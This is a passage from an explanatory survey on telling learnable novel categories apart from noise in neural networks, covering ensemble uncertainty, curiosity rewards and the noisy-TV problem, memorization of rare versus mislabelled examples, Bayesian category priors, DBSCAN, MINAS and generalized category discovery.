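| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 50/50 in every row. In the first row, each member divides its probability between the two answers, which is appropriate when ink has closed the top of a 4, and knowing which member to trust would not reduce the uncertainty. In the second row, the members predict opposite answers with certainty. At least one of them is wrong, and training on more images of this kind would show which.

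*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why the difference matters. If an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the network, the user should ask a person what it is. If something covers the object, a person can't identify it either, so the user should take another picture.

### How a letter and static can get the same result

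Ensemble members tend to agree on images that resemble many of their training images and may disagree on others. None of the digit reader's training images resembled an A, so one member may classify the A as a 4 and another as a 9. Their disagreement makes the mutual information high, which looks like a sign of novelty. But no training image resembled static either, so the members may disagree just as much about static.

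Ensemble members may also agree confidently on both new categories and noise. Every member that learns the toy digit reader's crossing-strokes feature will probably call the A a 4. Both parts of the entropy are then close to zero. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, most static likewise had lower mutual information than real digits.

The members of an ensemble may all assign equal probability to every digit, as Outlier Exposure trains a network to do on unfamiliar images. The average entropy, which is the aleatoric estimate, is then 3.3 bits. With ten digits, that is also the maximum for the aleatoric and epistemic estimates combined, so the mutual information, which is the epistemic estimate, must be zero. The ensemble would therefore classify its uncertainty about the letter A as purely aleatoric, although a child can learn the letter from a few examples. De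 Jong and colleagues credit earlier researchers with pointing out this flaw in the formula.

In all three cases, the entropy measures uncertainty about which known label to assign. Li and colleagues considered that the wrong question. Disagreement about the label doesn't indicate whether the image contains anything to learn.

Dietterich and Guyer give another reason to expect little from ensembles. If novelty scores measure the absence of familiar features, as their Familiarity Hypothesis holds, then estimating epistemic uncertainty over those same features should bring only modest improvements. Ten networks that all represent a dog with the features of a cat will all classify it as a cat. Dietterich and Guyer argue that the members of an ensemble would have to use different features, so that some represent what others miss. They infer this from the hypothesis and did not test it.

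Some researchers treat novelty as a kind of noise. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Agnostophilic Approaches* (McDougall, Rauchas and Rafe, 2025) addresses the objection that Bayesian methods cannot handle unknown classes. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the input, and calculating that total requires knowing every class that might have produced the input. The paper treats unknown inputs as highly corrupted data and tunes a Bayesian network until its confidence on known and unknown images differs by a consistent gap, for example 0.85 against 0.65. It reports results similar to those of traditional open-set methods. But nothing in this approach makes the network score a new category differently from a heavily corrupted image of a known one.

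### Tests of the split on real networks

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods that produce several predictions per image. The two estimates ranked images similarly, although their rankings should often differ if they captured different things. Their rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ranking, was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

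Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so a network has less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues used a related formula to estimate this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. The distance score carried no information about how much human annotators disagreed over an image, as one would want from a purely epistemic measure.

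Their test of epistemic uncertainty is less useful for finding new categories, because the "unfamiliar" images were ImageNet photographs with added corruption. An estimator scored well by flagging damaged pictures of known categories. The Mahalanobis method scored highest, but it had been trained on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its advantage disappeared under stronger corruption.

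*Position* (2025), a paper by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that aleatoric estimates detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as epistemic estimates do, and that epistemic estimates predict annotator disagreement about as well as aleatoric ones. It draws the broader conclusion that the two names describe what researchers hoped to measure rather than what the estimates respond to.

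De Jong and colleagues object that correlation between the estimates is the wrong test, because even two perfect estimates would correlate if the ambiguous images were also the unfamiliar ones. They instead changed one source of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment, they trained networks on between 1 and 100 percent of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In the other, they shuffled between none and all of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric estimate. They used the loss of accuracy to gauge how much uncertainty each change had added.

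For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate worked almost perfectly. It correlated at 0.97 with the accuracy lost to smaller training sets and at only 0.015 with the accuracy lost to shuffled labels. The aleatoric estimate failed because it responded to the amount of training data almost as strongly as to the shuffled labels.

The epistemic result did not hold for an ensemble whose members all started from the same pretrained network. Its epistemic estimates were very small, and the two kinds of uncertainty were almost completely mixed up. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's argument, since members that start from the same features should disagree little. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may also explain some of the earlier findings, because Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks for ImageNet. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation;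 according to de Jong and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 networks in the same benchmark were trained from scratch, and most of their estimates were even more strongly correlated.

So under good conditions, an epistemic estimate can be unaffected by random label errors. Label errors are only one of the three things called noise, and these experiments did not include static or new categories. De Jong and colleagues also measured averages over whole datasets, and they warn that good separation on average does not guarantee good separation for a single image.

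### Letting the network practise

A more direct way to test whether learning reduces an uncertainty is to train the network further and measure again. *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) describes a procedure that maps the inputs for which a group of models is uncertain, gathers more data there, retrains the models and repeats. Regions of epistemic uncertainty shrink while regions of aleatoric uncertainty remain, so if a region was uncertain on the first map but not on the last, its uncertainty was epistemic.

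To apply this test to strange images, the network should predict their content rather than their label. It could quickly learn to label static correctly, so a falling error would not mean that the static had a pattern. Suppose the network receives the left half of an image and has to predict the right half. If every pixel of the static is black (0) or white (1) at random, the best guess for each hidden pixel is 0.5. The squared error is then 0.25, and more training cannot lower it. On images of the letter A, the error might fall from 0.16 to 0.08 and then 0.04 as the network learns that a left leg and half a crossbar usually come with a right leg.

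The size of the error alone would be misleading, because an unfamiliar alphabet might start with the same error as the static, 0.25. Only the change in error over time would distinguish them. A small, steady error indicates something familiar, a falling error indicates something learnable, and a large error that stops falling suggests noise.

The network also has to be tested on new images, because if it practised repeatedly on one square of static, it could memorize every pixel and bring the error to zero. Measuring progress on a new category therefore takes several examples, some to learn from and others to test on. A single A is not enough unless the network can use prior knowledge to produce convincing variations of it.

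### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, made learning progress into a general theory of curiosity, building on his work from the early 1990s. His learner stores everything it observes and keeps trying to compress the record. Whenever it finds a better way to compress the record, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

reward = L_old(D) − L_new(D)

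where D is the record so far and L is the number of bits needed to store it before or after the improvement.

The invented bit counts from the discussion of minimum description length illustrate this. With only a model of digits, ten As take 3,500 bits to encode. With a template that takes 600 bits, each A takes 150 more, for a total of 2,100, so the reward for learning the template is the 1,400 bits saved. Ten squares of static take 7,840 bits both before and after learning, so the reward is zero.

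Schmidhuber contrasts this with the usual definition of surprise in information theory, under which white noise is the most surprising data possible. He describes one learner that always sits in the dark and another that faces a screen of white noise. Both inputs are boring because neither learner can make further progress: the first can predict the dark perfectly almost at once, and the second can never predict the noise. He counts data as novel only if it has a regularity that the learner has not yet discovered.

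His definition depends on the learner as well as the data. The learner also loses interest in data it can't yet compress if its experience suggests that it never will, or that doing so would take too much effort. A lack of progress therefore shows only that this learner, with its present abilities and limits on effort, found no pattern.

### The noisy television

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, provides the clearest demonstrations of what happens without such a rule. If rewards are rare, random actions may never lead to one, so researchers add a curiosity reward for reaching situations that the agent predicts badly.

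In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games. Each agent looks at the screen, chooses an action and predicts features of the next screen, and the size of its error is its reward. The agents did surprisingly well, and one got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. without any reward for doing so. The researchers think curiosity suits games because designers build them to keep showing the player something new.

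A weakness of the method is that the reward never runs out when what happens next is random, because even a perfect model makes errors. Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in the games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze, and the only external reward was in the room furthest away. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, but agents with the curiosity reward added typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

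Learning became much slower. In principle, the agent can stay where it is, change channels and collect a reward for each unpredictable picture. Some agents that trained for long enough still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Burda and colleagues note that errors can also persist in an environment that is not truly random, if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple or the observations leave out relevant information. An agent that seeks out errors will then keep returning to a puzzle it cannot solve, much as it keeps watching the television.

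### Attempts to turn the television off

One early remedy was to have the agent predict only features that help identify the action it has just taken. Such features should ignore static that the agent can't influence. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fails once the agent has a remote control, because the changing picture then reveals the agent's action.

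In random network distillation (RND), one network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its output for the current image rather than predict a future one. The output for a given image never changes, so the error falls each time the image returns, but frames of white noise don't repeat. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an RND agent that could watch fresh static on a television at any time still got its highest curiosity rewards from doing so. Adding a memory, so that the reward depends on how new a surprise is rather than how large, reduced the attraction and brought a moderate gain (0.9 against 0.85). With the memory, RND was the only curiosity method tested that did better than an agent with no curiosity reward.

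*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared RND with an agent that explores to reach a particular goal. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television. It also visited 91 percent of all possible states, compared with 36 percent for the goal-directed agent, but the television had created many of those states and there was nothing to learn from them. Success rates fell by about 11 percent for RND and 8 percent for the goal-directed agent, a much smaller difference. The goal-directed agent may avoid the television only because it doesn't lead to the goal, so the result isn't evidence that the agent can recognize noise.

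Other methods try to reward only epistemic uncertainty. One approach is to train an ensemble and reward disagreement between its members instead of their error. Once the members have seen enough static, they should all predict the same average grey, so their disagreement disappears even though their error remains. AMA, a method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, predicts how much the next observation will vary and subtracts this from the squared error. For black-and-white static, the squared error and the expected variation are both 0.25, so the reward is zero. Both methods need many noisy images before they can discount the noise.

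Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), one network predicts the next observation, and a second network predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

expected log error before the update − log error now

The reward is log 2, or about 0.69, when the error falls from 0.16 to 0.08, and zero for static, where the error stays at 0.25. The method uses the second network because individual errors fluctuate. If the agent compared only the errors of two versions of the model, the reward could be negative even when the model had learned something. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the averaged reward is zero only when the model has learned nothing.

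One experiment tested LPM on pairs of handwritten digits. In one sequence, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and in the other, a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both sequences fell to zero within about 150 steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two sequences along the way. A method that rewards dissimilarity to earlier observations kept giving higher rewards to the random sequence throughout.

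LPM still gave some reward for the random sequence at first, probably because the network had to learn what an average digit looks like. So early progress doesn't prove there is a lasting pattern, and an observer has to wait to see whether the progress continues.

Hou and colleagues also used MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley, and counted how many of 100 regions of possible positions and speeds each agent visited. In the noisy version, one action replaced the agent's observation with random numbers:

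| Method | Reward based on | Visited without noise | Visited with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble | disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | error in matching a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | error minus expected variation | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse dynamics | error in features tied to actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding noise reduced exploration least for LPM and most for the features that a remote control can fool. But LPM's lead over the ensemble is weak evidence, because each figure averages only five runs and LPM's results with noise had a standard deviation of nearly 15 percentage points. Without noise, the ensemble explored considerably more than LPM.

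LPM also explored the most in a three-room maze with a wall of flickering pixels. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, its reward faded as the agent got to know the first areas and jumped when the agent entered a new one, as a signal for learnable novelty should. However, a digit reader that receives a single letter A has to wait for another, unlike an agent that can return to a place as often as it needs to.

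### Rare examples and wrong labels

The same problem occurs in the training data, where every image has a label. Some images are hard to learn because they show a rare variety of their class, and others because they are mislabelled. A network should learn from the rare images and ignore the mislabelled ones.

Suppose a set of digits contains one image that looks like a 9 with an odd hook, labelled 4. Perhaps some people write their 4s that way, or perhaps the annotator made a mistake. If the chance that such a style exists is 1 in 100, and annotators mislabel 1 in 100 images of a 9 as a 4, the two explanations are about equally likely. The pixels and the label are the same in both cases, so examining the image more closely won't help. A second hooked image labelled 4 would make the new style about a hundred times as likely as two independent mistakes. (If the same annotator mislabels every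 hooked 9, the repetition proves nothing.)

The network's own scores don't distinguish the two cases either. In both, the network gives the label "4" a low probability, so the training loss is large, and the network can reduce it only by memorizing the image.

Vitaly Feldman has argued that memorizing such images can be the right thing to do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) explains that he models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and most rare. Suppose that 1,000 rare varieties together make up a tenth of all images, and that the training set has 10,000 images. Each rare variety then appears once on average, and about 37 percent appear exactly once. A network that ignored everything it had seen only once would learn nothing about those varieties, which make up about 3.7 percent of future images. Memorizing a mislabelled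 image usually does less damage, because few future images will closely resemble it. If the network can't tell rare images from mislabelled ones, it may do best to memorize both.

This explains why memorizing training examples can be the right strategy for a network even when it cannot distinguish the valid ones from the mistakes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* calls separating atypical examples from noise critical and under-appreciated. It notes that practitioners sometimes filter out rare but valid images as outliers or generate extra variations of corrupted ones.

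Evidence is mixed on whether the loss can separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones in rare classes. According to *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023), one study found that the mislabelled images often have larger losses, while another found that neither loss nor confidence could distinguish the two groups. A third found that an image's loss curve over training, which tracks learning progress on that image, can distinguish them even when the loss at any one moment can't.

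D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tried to make those curves diverge. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20 percent of the images were atypical, 20 percent had shuffled labels and 60 percent were typical. In one version, the atypical images were those that appeared once, while typical images appeared twice. In another, they were the images that scored lowest on an existing measure of how well an image fits the rest of its dataset. During training, the researchers tracked the probability the network gave each image's assigned label.

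With ordinary training, the probabilities of the atypical and mislabelled images overlapped heavily, and increasingly so until they could not be used to tell the two groups apart. The researchers then trained the network with randomly flipped and shifted copies of every image. The probabilities of the atypical images rose much faster, while those of the mislabelled ones stayed low until late in training, when the network began to memorize them. The separation was best, and lasted for the whole of training, when the network received altered copies only of the 20 percent of images it currently found hardest, starting after the first three epochs (passes through the data).

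A plausible explanation is that an altered picture of an unusual horse still shares some features with other horses, so the network can connect it to features it has already learned. A picture of a horse labelled as a different animal conflicts with the correctly labelled horses. The network can reduce its loss on such a picture only by memorizing its details, which is harder if those details keep changing.

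The experiment supports using learning progress as a test, but its conditions were favourable. Images that appear once instead of twice are hardly rare in Feldman's sense, since the same dataset contains many similar pictures. The images with the lowest typicality scores may include some that CIFAR's own annotators mislabelled. The researchers shuffled labels at random, whereas real annotators tend to confuse similar classes. The targeted copies separated the groups best but did not always produce the best classifier. On CIFAR-100, altering every image gave higher accuracy (54.3 percent against 48.8 in the first version).

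The altered copies also seem to remove the need for several examples by turning one image into many, but this works only because the researchers already knew that a horse is still a horse when its image is flipped left to right. The same flip would make a handwritten b look very like a d. For an unfamiliar symbol, a network would first need information about which changes leave it the same symbol, and a single example can't provide that.

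## When several strange inputs form a new category

When a network trained to read digits is shown ten images of the letter A, the images resemble one another but none of the digits, so they form a new group. Ten images of random static should not form such a group. Clustering, which groups items by similarity without labels, is therefore a promising way to separate new categories from noise. It still needs a rule for how many similar items are enough to count as a category, and features that make members of the same category look similar.

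### Reserving probability for unseen categories

A softmax divides all its probability among the known classes. Some Bayesian models of categorization hold a little back. The best known is the psychologist John Anderson's rational model of 1991, which assumes a fixed "coupling probability" c that any two objects belong to the same category. As Navarro and Kemp (2017) explain in *None of the above*, this assumption leads to a simple prior for the next object. After n objects, of which nₖ belong to category k, the probabilities are

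p(category k) = nₖ / (n + α)  and  p(new category) = α / (n + α)

where α = (1 − c)/c. After one object, the chance that the next belongs with it is 1/(1 + α), which is c again. Anderson used c = 0.3, so α was about 2.3, and an unseen category counted for about as much as a category with two known members.

Statisticians call this prior the Chinese restaurant process. Each new customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits at an empty one. The number of tables has no limit, but it grows slowly. With α = 1, the first 100 customers occupy about 5 tables on average, and the first 10,000 occupy about 10.

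The prior does not depend on the object's features. To include them, the model multiplies each category's prior probability by a likelihood, which is the probability of those features if the object belonged to that category. For a new category, the likelihood is an average over all the categories that might exist. The restaurant prior and a distribution of features for each category together form a Dirichlet process mixture, which can add clusters as data arrives instead of fixing their number in advance.

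A plain Dirichlet process mixture assigns every item to a cluster, so a lone square of static becomes a category with one member. Adding a noise component can fix this. Suppose any item has a 2 percent chance of being noise, with features drawn uniformly from the whole feature space, and a 98 percent chance of following the restaurant prior.

### One strange image and four similar ones

Suppose the digit reader has already sorted n = 100 images into known clusters, with α = 1, and then receives an image far from all of them. The prior probability is 0.98 × 1/101, or about 0.0097, for a new cluster and 0.02 for noise. A new cluster could be centred anywhere, so assume that the image's features are equally likely under a new cluster and under noise. The odds of a new category versus noise are then 0.0097 to 0.02, or about 1 to 2.

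The appearance of the image did not affect that result. If α were 3 instead of 1, the odds for the same image would be 1.4 to 1 in favour of a new category.

Four strange images that lie close together could form one new cluster, or they could all be noise. The first image still favors neither explanation, because the cluster could have been anywhere. But if the density inside the cluster is 100 times the density of the noise, each of the other three is 100 times more probable if it belongs to the cluster than if it is noise. So the four images together are a million times more probable if they form a cluster than if they are all noise.

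The prior probability of the cluster explanation is

0.98⁴ × (1 × 1 × 2 × 3) / (101 × 102 × 103 × 104) ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁸

The numbers in brackets on top are α for the first image, then the cluster's size as each later image joins it. The prior probability of four noise items is 0.02⁴, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Here are the odds as the images arrive:

| Similar strange images | Prior odds of a cluster | Factor from similarity | Final odds of a cluster |
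|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 100 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 10,000 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1,000,000 | 313,000 |

The prior still favours noise by about three to one with four images, but their similarity overwhelms it.

The result depends on several assumptions. If the cluster's density were only 10 times that of the noise, the odds for four images would be 313 to 1. The calculation also leaves out mixed explanations, such as three images forming a cluster and the fourth being noise. Most importantly, it assumes that noise items are independent and spread evenly, so they rarely fall close together.

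The number of earlier images matters too. With n = 10,000, the same four images leave odds of about 290 to 1 in favour of noise, and it takes ten similar images to make a cluster more likely than noise. This caution is sensible because about 200 of the 10,000 images should be noise. A cluster 100 times as dense as the noise might cover a hundredth of the feature space, and a region of that size would contain two noise images on average, and quite often four.

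### How people judge whether something new is coming

Under Anderson's prior, the chance of a new category depends only on α and the number of objects so far. A new species is therefore as likely after an insect trap has caught six beetles of one species as after it has caught six insects of six species. That seems wrong, and Navarro and Kemp tested whether people agree.

In their first experiment, 200 people saw lists from 29 imaginary insect traps. Each trap held up to six insects, identified only by codes such as GX12, and participants judged the probability that the next insect would belong to a new species. Adding an insect from a species already in the trap lowered their estimate by 9.2 percentage points on average, while adding one from a new species raised it by 7.5 points. Anderson's prior can't produce the second effect, because every additional insect increases n and so reduces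 α/(n + α). (These figures come from the 158 participants whose answers followed a common pattern. Including the others barely changed the averages.)

One repair is to add a discount d between 0 and 1. If K is the number of categories seen so far, the probabilities become

p(category k) = (nₖ − d) / (n + α)  and  p(new category) = (α + Kd) / (n + α)

Part of each category's weight goes toward the probability of a new category. With the values that best fit the first experiment (α = −0.19 and d = 0.76), the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is 75 percent after six insects of six species, but 23 percent after five of one species and one of another. Anderson's prior, with its own best-fitting α, gives 36 percent in both cases.

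The second experiment used lists of 12 specimens from 2 to 10 categories. For the same number of specimens and categories, people expected more new categories if the specimens were unevenly distributed. Moving one specimen from a common category to a rarer one lowered their estimate by 0.9 points on average. A model with fixed α and d can't explain this small effect, because it uses only the totals n and K.

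A hierarchical Bayesian model treats α and d as unknown and learns them from the counts. Suppose a learner with α = 0 has seen two specimens of category X and one of category Y. The probability that the next is another Y is (1 − d)/3, which is three times as high for d = 0.25 as for d = 0.75. The probability of another X is (2 − d)/3, which is only 1.4 times as high for the lower d. A second Y is therefore stronger evidence for a low d than a third X would be, and after seeing it the learner expects fewer new categories.

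The hierarchical model that learns both values fitted the second experiment best, with a squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.027 for the same model with fixed values and 1.147 for Anderson's model. Navarro and Kemp also simulated the best-fitting model across a wide range of its four adjustable settings. All three effects always had the same direction as in people's judgements, so this match did not depend on finely tuned settings.

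Two further experiments, each with about 400 people, also tested the effect of similarity. Participants learned the names of shapes in an alien language, then decided whether one more shape belonged to a known category or a new one. They chose "new" 71 percent of the time for a shape far from the nearest known example and 47 percent of the time for a closer one. They also chose "new" less often when a distant category had more members, even though they hardly ever put the shape in that category.

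A model with fixed α and d has trouble explaining this last result. If the distant category is too dissimilar to be a candidate, the choice is between a new category and the nearest one, which always had one member. The prior odds of a new category over the nearest one are (α + Kd)/(1 − d), which don't depend on the size of the distant category. In a hierarchical model, a larger distant category changes the learned values of α and d, and so affects the choice.

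The final experiment showed people only one of the known shapes and gave just the names of the others, so similarity stayed constant while the counts changed. Larger known categories still made people less willing to choose "new", and additional categories generally made them more willing. With values fitted to the previous experiment, the hierarchical models' predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for the fixed versions. A model that ignored category sizes also reached 0.90, so the correlations alone are weak evidence for the hierarchical models. Stronger evidence is that only the hierarchical models, of all those tested, reproduced the main effects of both the counts and similarity.

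So people will call a single object new, and how readily they do so depends on the variety they have seen. But participants couldn't answer "noise". Every object had a name, so six different objects suggested a varied world. Six squares of static also differ from one another, and a discount model without a noise component would treat them as six categories and predict a seventh. Counts alone can't distinguish many new categories from the noise of a broken camera.

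### Noise points in DBSCAN

DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm published in 1996, labels points that belong to no cluster as noise. The user chooses a radius ε and a minimum number of points m. A point with at least m points within ε, counting itself, is a core point, and core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster. Any other point within ε of a core point joins a cluster as a border point. The remaining points are noise.

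Suppose seven images have a single feature, with values 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 5 and 9, and let ε = 0.3 and m = 3. The images at 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 each have a neighbour on each side, so they are core points. Those at 1.0 and 1.8 have only one neighbour each and join the cluster as border points. The images at 5 and 9 are noise. Another image at 5.1 would also be noise, even if it and the image at 5 were the first two examples of a new letter.

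DBSCAN's noise label therefore means only that an item has too few close neighbours so far. It is a reasonable provisional label for a lone A or a lone square of static, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

The label also depends on the radius ε, and a radius that is too large can turn static into a cluster. If each square of static has 784 pixels drawn at random between 0 and 1, nearly every pair of squares is between 10.7 and 12.2 units apart in pixel space. If two As were typically 7 units apart, a radius of 8 would group the As and leave the static as noise, while a radius of 12.5 would connect nearly all the static into one cluster.

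### Waiting for more examples in a data stream

In a deployed system, strange inputs arrive one at a time among familiar ones. *MINAS* (de Faria, Carvalho and Gama, 2016) presents an algorithm that postpones its decision about each strange input until it has others to compare it with. An earlier algorithm, OLINDDA, already stored unexplained inputs and clustered them, but it modeled only one "normal" class and put everything new in a single novelty class. ECSMiner, also earlier, handled several known classes, but it needed the true labels of its inputs after a delay, and it couldn't separate two new classes that arrived in the same period.

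MINAS starts from labelled data and divides each known class into small clusters (100 in the main setting). For each cluster it stores the time of the latest example, along with the number of examples, their sum and the sum of their squares, which it can use to compute a centre and a radius. If a new input falls within the radius of the nearest cluster, it gets that cluster's label. Otherwise, MINAS marks it "unknown" and puts it in a buffer.

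Once the buffer holds 2,000 inputs, the algorithm clusters them and tests each cluster for cohesion with the formula

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a measures how far the cluster's members spread around their centre, and b is the distance from that centre to the nearest known cluster. A positive s means that the cluster is tight compared with its distance from anything familiar. The cluster must also reach a minimum size, which is 20 if a buffer of 2,000 goes into 100 clusters.

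With invented values, four groups in the digit reader's buffer might come out like this:

| Group | Members | Spread a | Distance b | Cohesion s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 40 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 | passes both tests |
| Letter Q | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 | too few members |
| 7s with a crossbar | 30 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.38 | passes both tests |
| Static | 60 | 9 | 7 | −0.22 | not cohesive |

A cluster that passes both tests may still belong to a known class. MINAS compares b with a threshold, which in the main setting is 1.1 times the spread of the nearest known cluster. If that spread is 1.5, the threshold is 1.65, so the crossed 7s become an extension of the class 7. The As become a new class after MINAS checks that they don't match an old class that has been absent from recent data. MINAS can then classify a new A immediately.

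When a cluster fails, MINAS deletes it but leaves its members in the buffer for the next attempt. It removes them only when they have been there longer than a set period. The algorithm never identifies the static as noise, and it removes the Qs in the same way if too few others arrive in time.

De Faria and colleagues compared MINAS with OLINDDA and with a version of ECSMiner that received no labels after training. They report that MINAS found both new classes in a simple artificial stream without a classification error. A harder artificial stream had 20 classes, 13 of them new. MINAS detected new classes at first, but after the first 100,000 inputs it misclassified them as extensions of known classes because the threshold separated new classes from extensions poorly. ECSMiner made fewer such errors there because it never classifies inputs as extensions, but it also reported many separate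 novelties.

On network traffic records that included attacks, MINAS kept classification errors low and declared the fewest new classes, but it left more inputs unknown than the other methods. De Faria and colleagues think its stricter tests may be the reason. The scoring matched each declared class to the real class that supplied most of its members, so it didn't measure how well MINAS discarded noise.

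### Category discovery in deep networks

Both DBSCAN and MINAS use whatever features they are given. With the network that gave dogs the features of cats, they would put every dog in the cat cluster. Deep-learning research on category discovery tries to avoid this by learning the features and the groups together. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) contrasts this research with open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection, which flag unknown inputs but don't group them. In novel category discovery, the system gets labelled images of known classes and an unlabelled pool that contains only new classes. In generalized category discovery, the unlabelled pool contains both known and new classes.

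The network learns from the labelled classes which differences matter. One early approach trains a network to predict whether two labelled images belong to the same class, then applies it to pairs of unlabelled images. A network trained this way on digits could learn that slant and stroke thickness don't distinguish one digit from another, and then ignore them when it compares letters. This works only if the new categories vary in similar ways. As He and colleagues note, novel category discovery assumes that known and new categories are semantically very similar, so it depends on a kind of prior knowledge, although not on explicit relations between concepts.

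SimGCD, a common baseline for generalized category discovery, learns a vector μₖ, called a prototype, for every known or new category. As described by Wang (2026), in *Robust Generalized Category Discovery*, an image with feature vector h belongs to category k with probability

p(k) = exp(cos(h, μₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(h, μⱼ)/τ)

where cos measures how closely two vectors align and τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Labels pull the prototypes of known classes towards their images. For unlabelled images, the network makes two altered copies and learns to give both the same prediction. Another term in the loss rewards spreading predictions evenly over the prototypes, because otherwise the network might put everything into a few of them.

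The usual set-up also gives the system the number of categories. Few methods for novel category discovery estimate this number. One that does uses some of the known classes as probes, clusters the data with different numbers of clusters, and chooses the number that best recovers the probe classes while giving well-formed clusters. A Dirichlet process mixture doesn't need the number, but someone still has to choose α or a prior for it.

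The system has no names for the new categories, so researchers score it by finding the one-to-one matching of clusters to true classes that gives the highest accuracy. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) points out that only the outputs for new categories are interchangeable, because labels fix the meaning of the others. If scorers could rename every output, a network that put every 4 under a new output and every A under the output for 4 would get a perfect score.

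He and colleagues re-implemented many of these methods and compared them on standard datasets. Large pretrained networks, information about category hierarchies, and training that moves from easier to harder material all helped. Assigning labels, estimating the number of categories, and handling scenes with several objects remained difficult. In *Sharpness-aware Dynamic Anchor Selection for Generalized Category Discovery*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose representative images for each unknown class based on the density of their neighbourhood and the network's confidence, and report the best results so far on several benchmarks.

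### Whether the benchmarks contain noise

Peng and colleagues also aim to reduce noise, but they mean errors in pseudo-labels, the provisional labels that a network gives unlabelled images during training. *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) and *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* both define the unlabelled set as samples from known and novel categories, so every image has a correct category and the system never has to reject one.

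A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show how a method handles static. If someone added a thousand squares of static to the pool, SimGCD would have to assign each one to some prototype, because its probabilities across the categories add up to one, as the digit reader's do. The term that spreads predictions evenly might even lead it to give the static its own prototype.

Wang's preprint comes closest to including noise. Wang notes that existing methods assume clean images, and tests pools in which an unknown fraction have blur, sensor noise or similar damage. The damaged images still belong to real classes, like the smudged 4, and the system must classify them correctly. Wang argues that new categories are especially vulnerable because they have no clean labelled images to anchor their prototypes. If damage affects an image's features more than its class does, damaged images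 of different things will resemble one another more than they resemble clean images of their own class.

The proposed method, Robust-GCD, first checks each image for damage without trying to identify the object. It measures six properties, including sharpness, contrast and brightness, and scores how unusual they are compared with those of clean labelled images. It then uses these scores to estimate the damaged fraction of the pool. About half of the clean images in the pool should look more ordinary than the median clean labelled image. If only 400 of 1,000 pool images do, the method estimates that about 800 are clean and 200 are damaged.

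Robust-GCD then compares the suspect images with copies of labelled images damaged in 90 ways (18 kinds of damage at five strengths). It applies the closest-matching damage to labelled images to create training examples with known labels. Later it does the same with images it has confidently assigned to new categories. If none of the 90 is close enough, it can fit a new kind of damage.

Wang reports that the method recovered 43 to 96 percent of the accuracy that SimGCD lost to damaged images across five datasets, and more than 60 percent on four of the five. This result, from a single-author preprint, suggests that measuring image quality separately from content can help keep corruption from disrupting category discovery. But the method corrects for damage in images that have a class, so it would still assign a class to an image that has none. Images from an unfamiliar category with unusual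 brightness or texture might also look damaged.

### Artefacts that cluster and categories that never do

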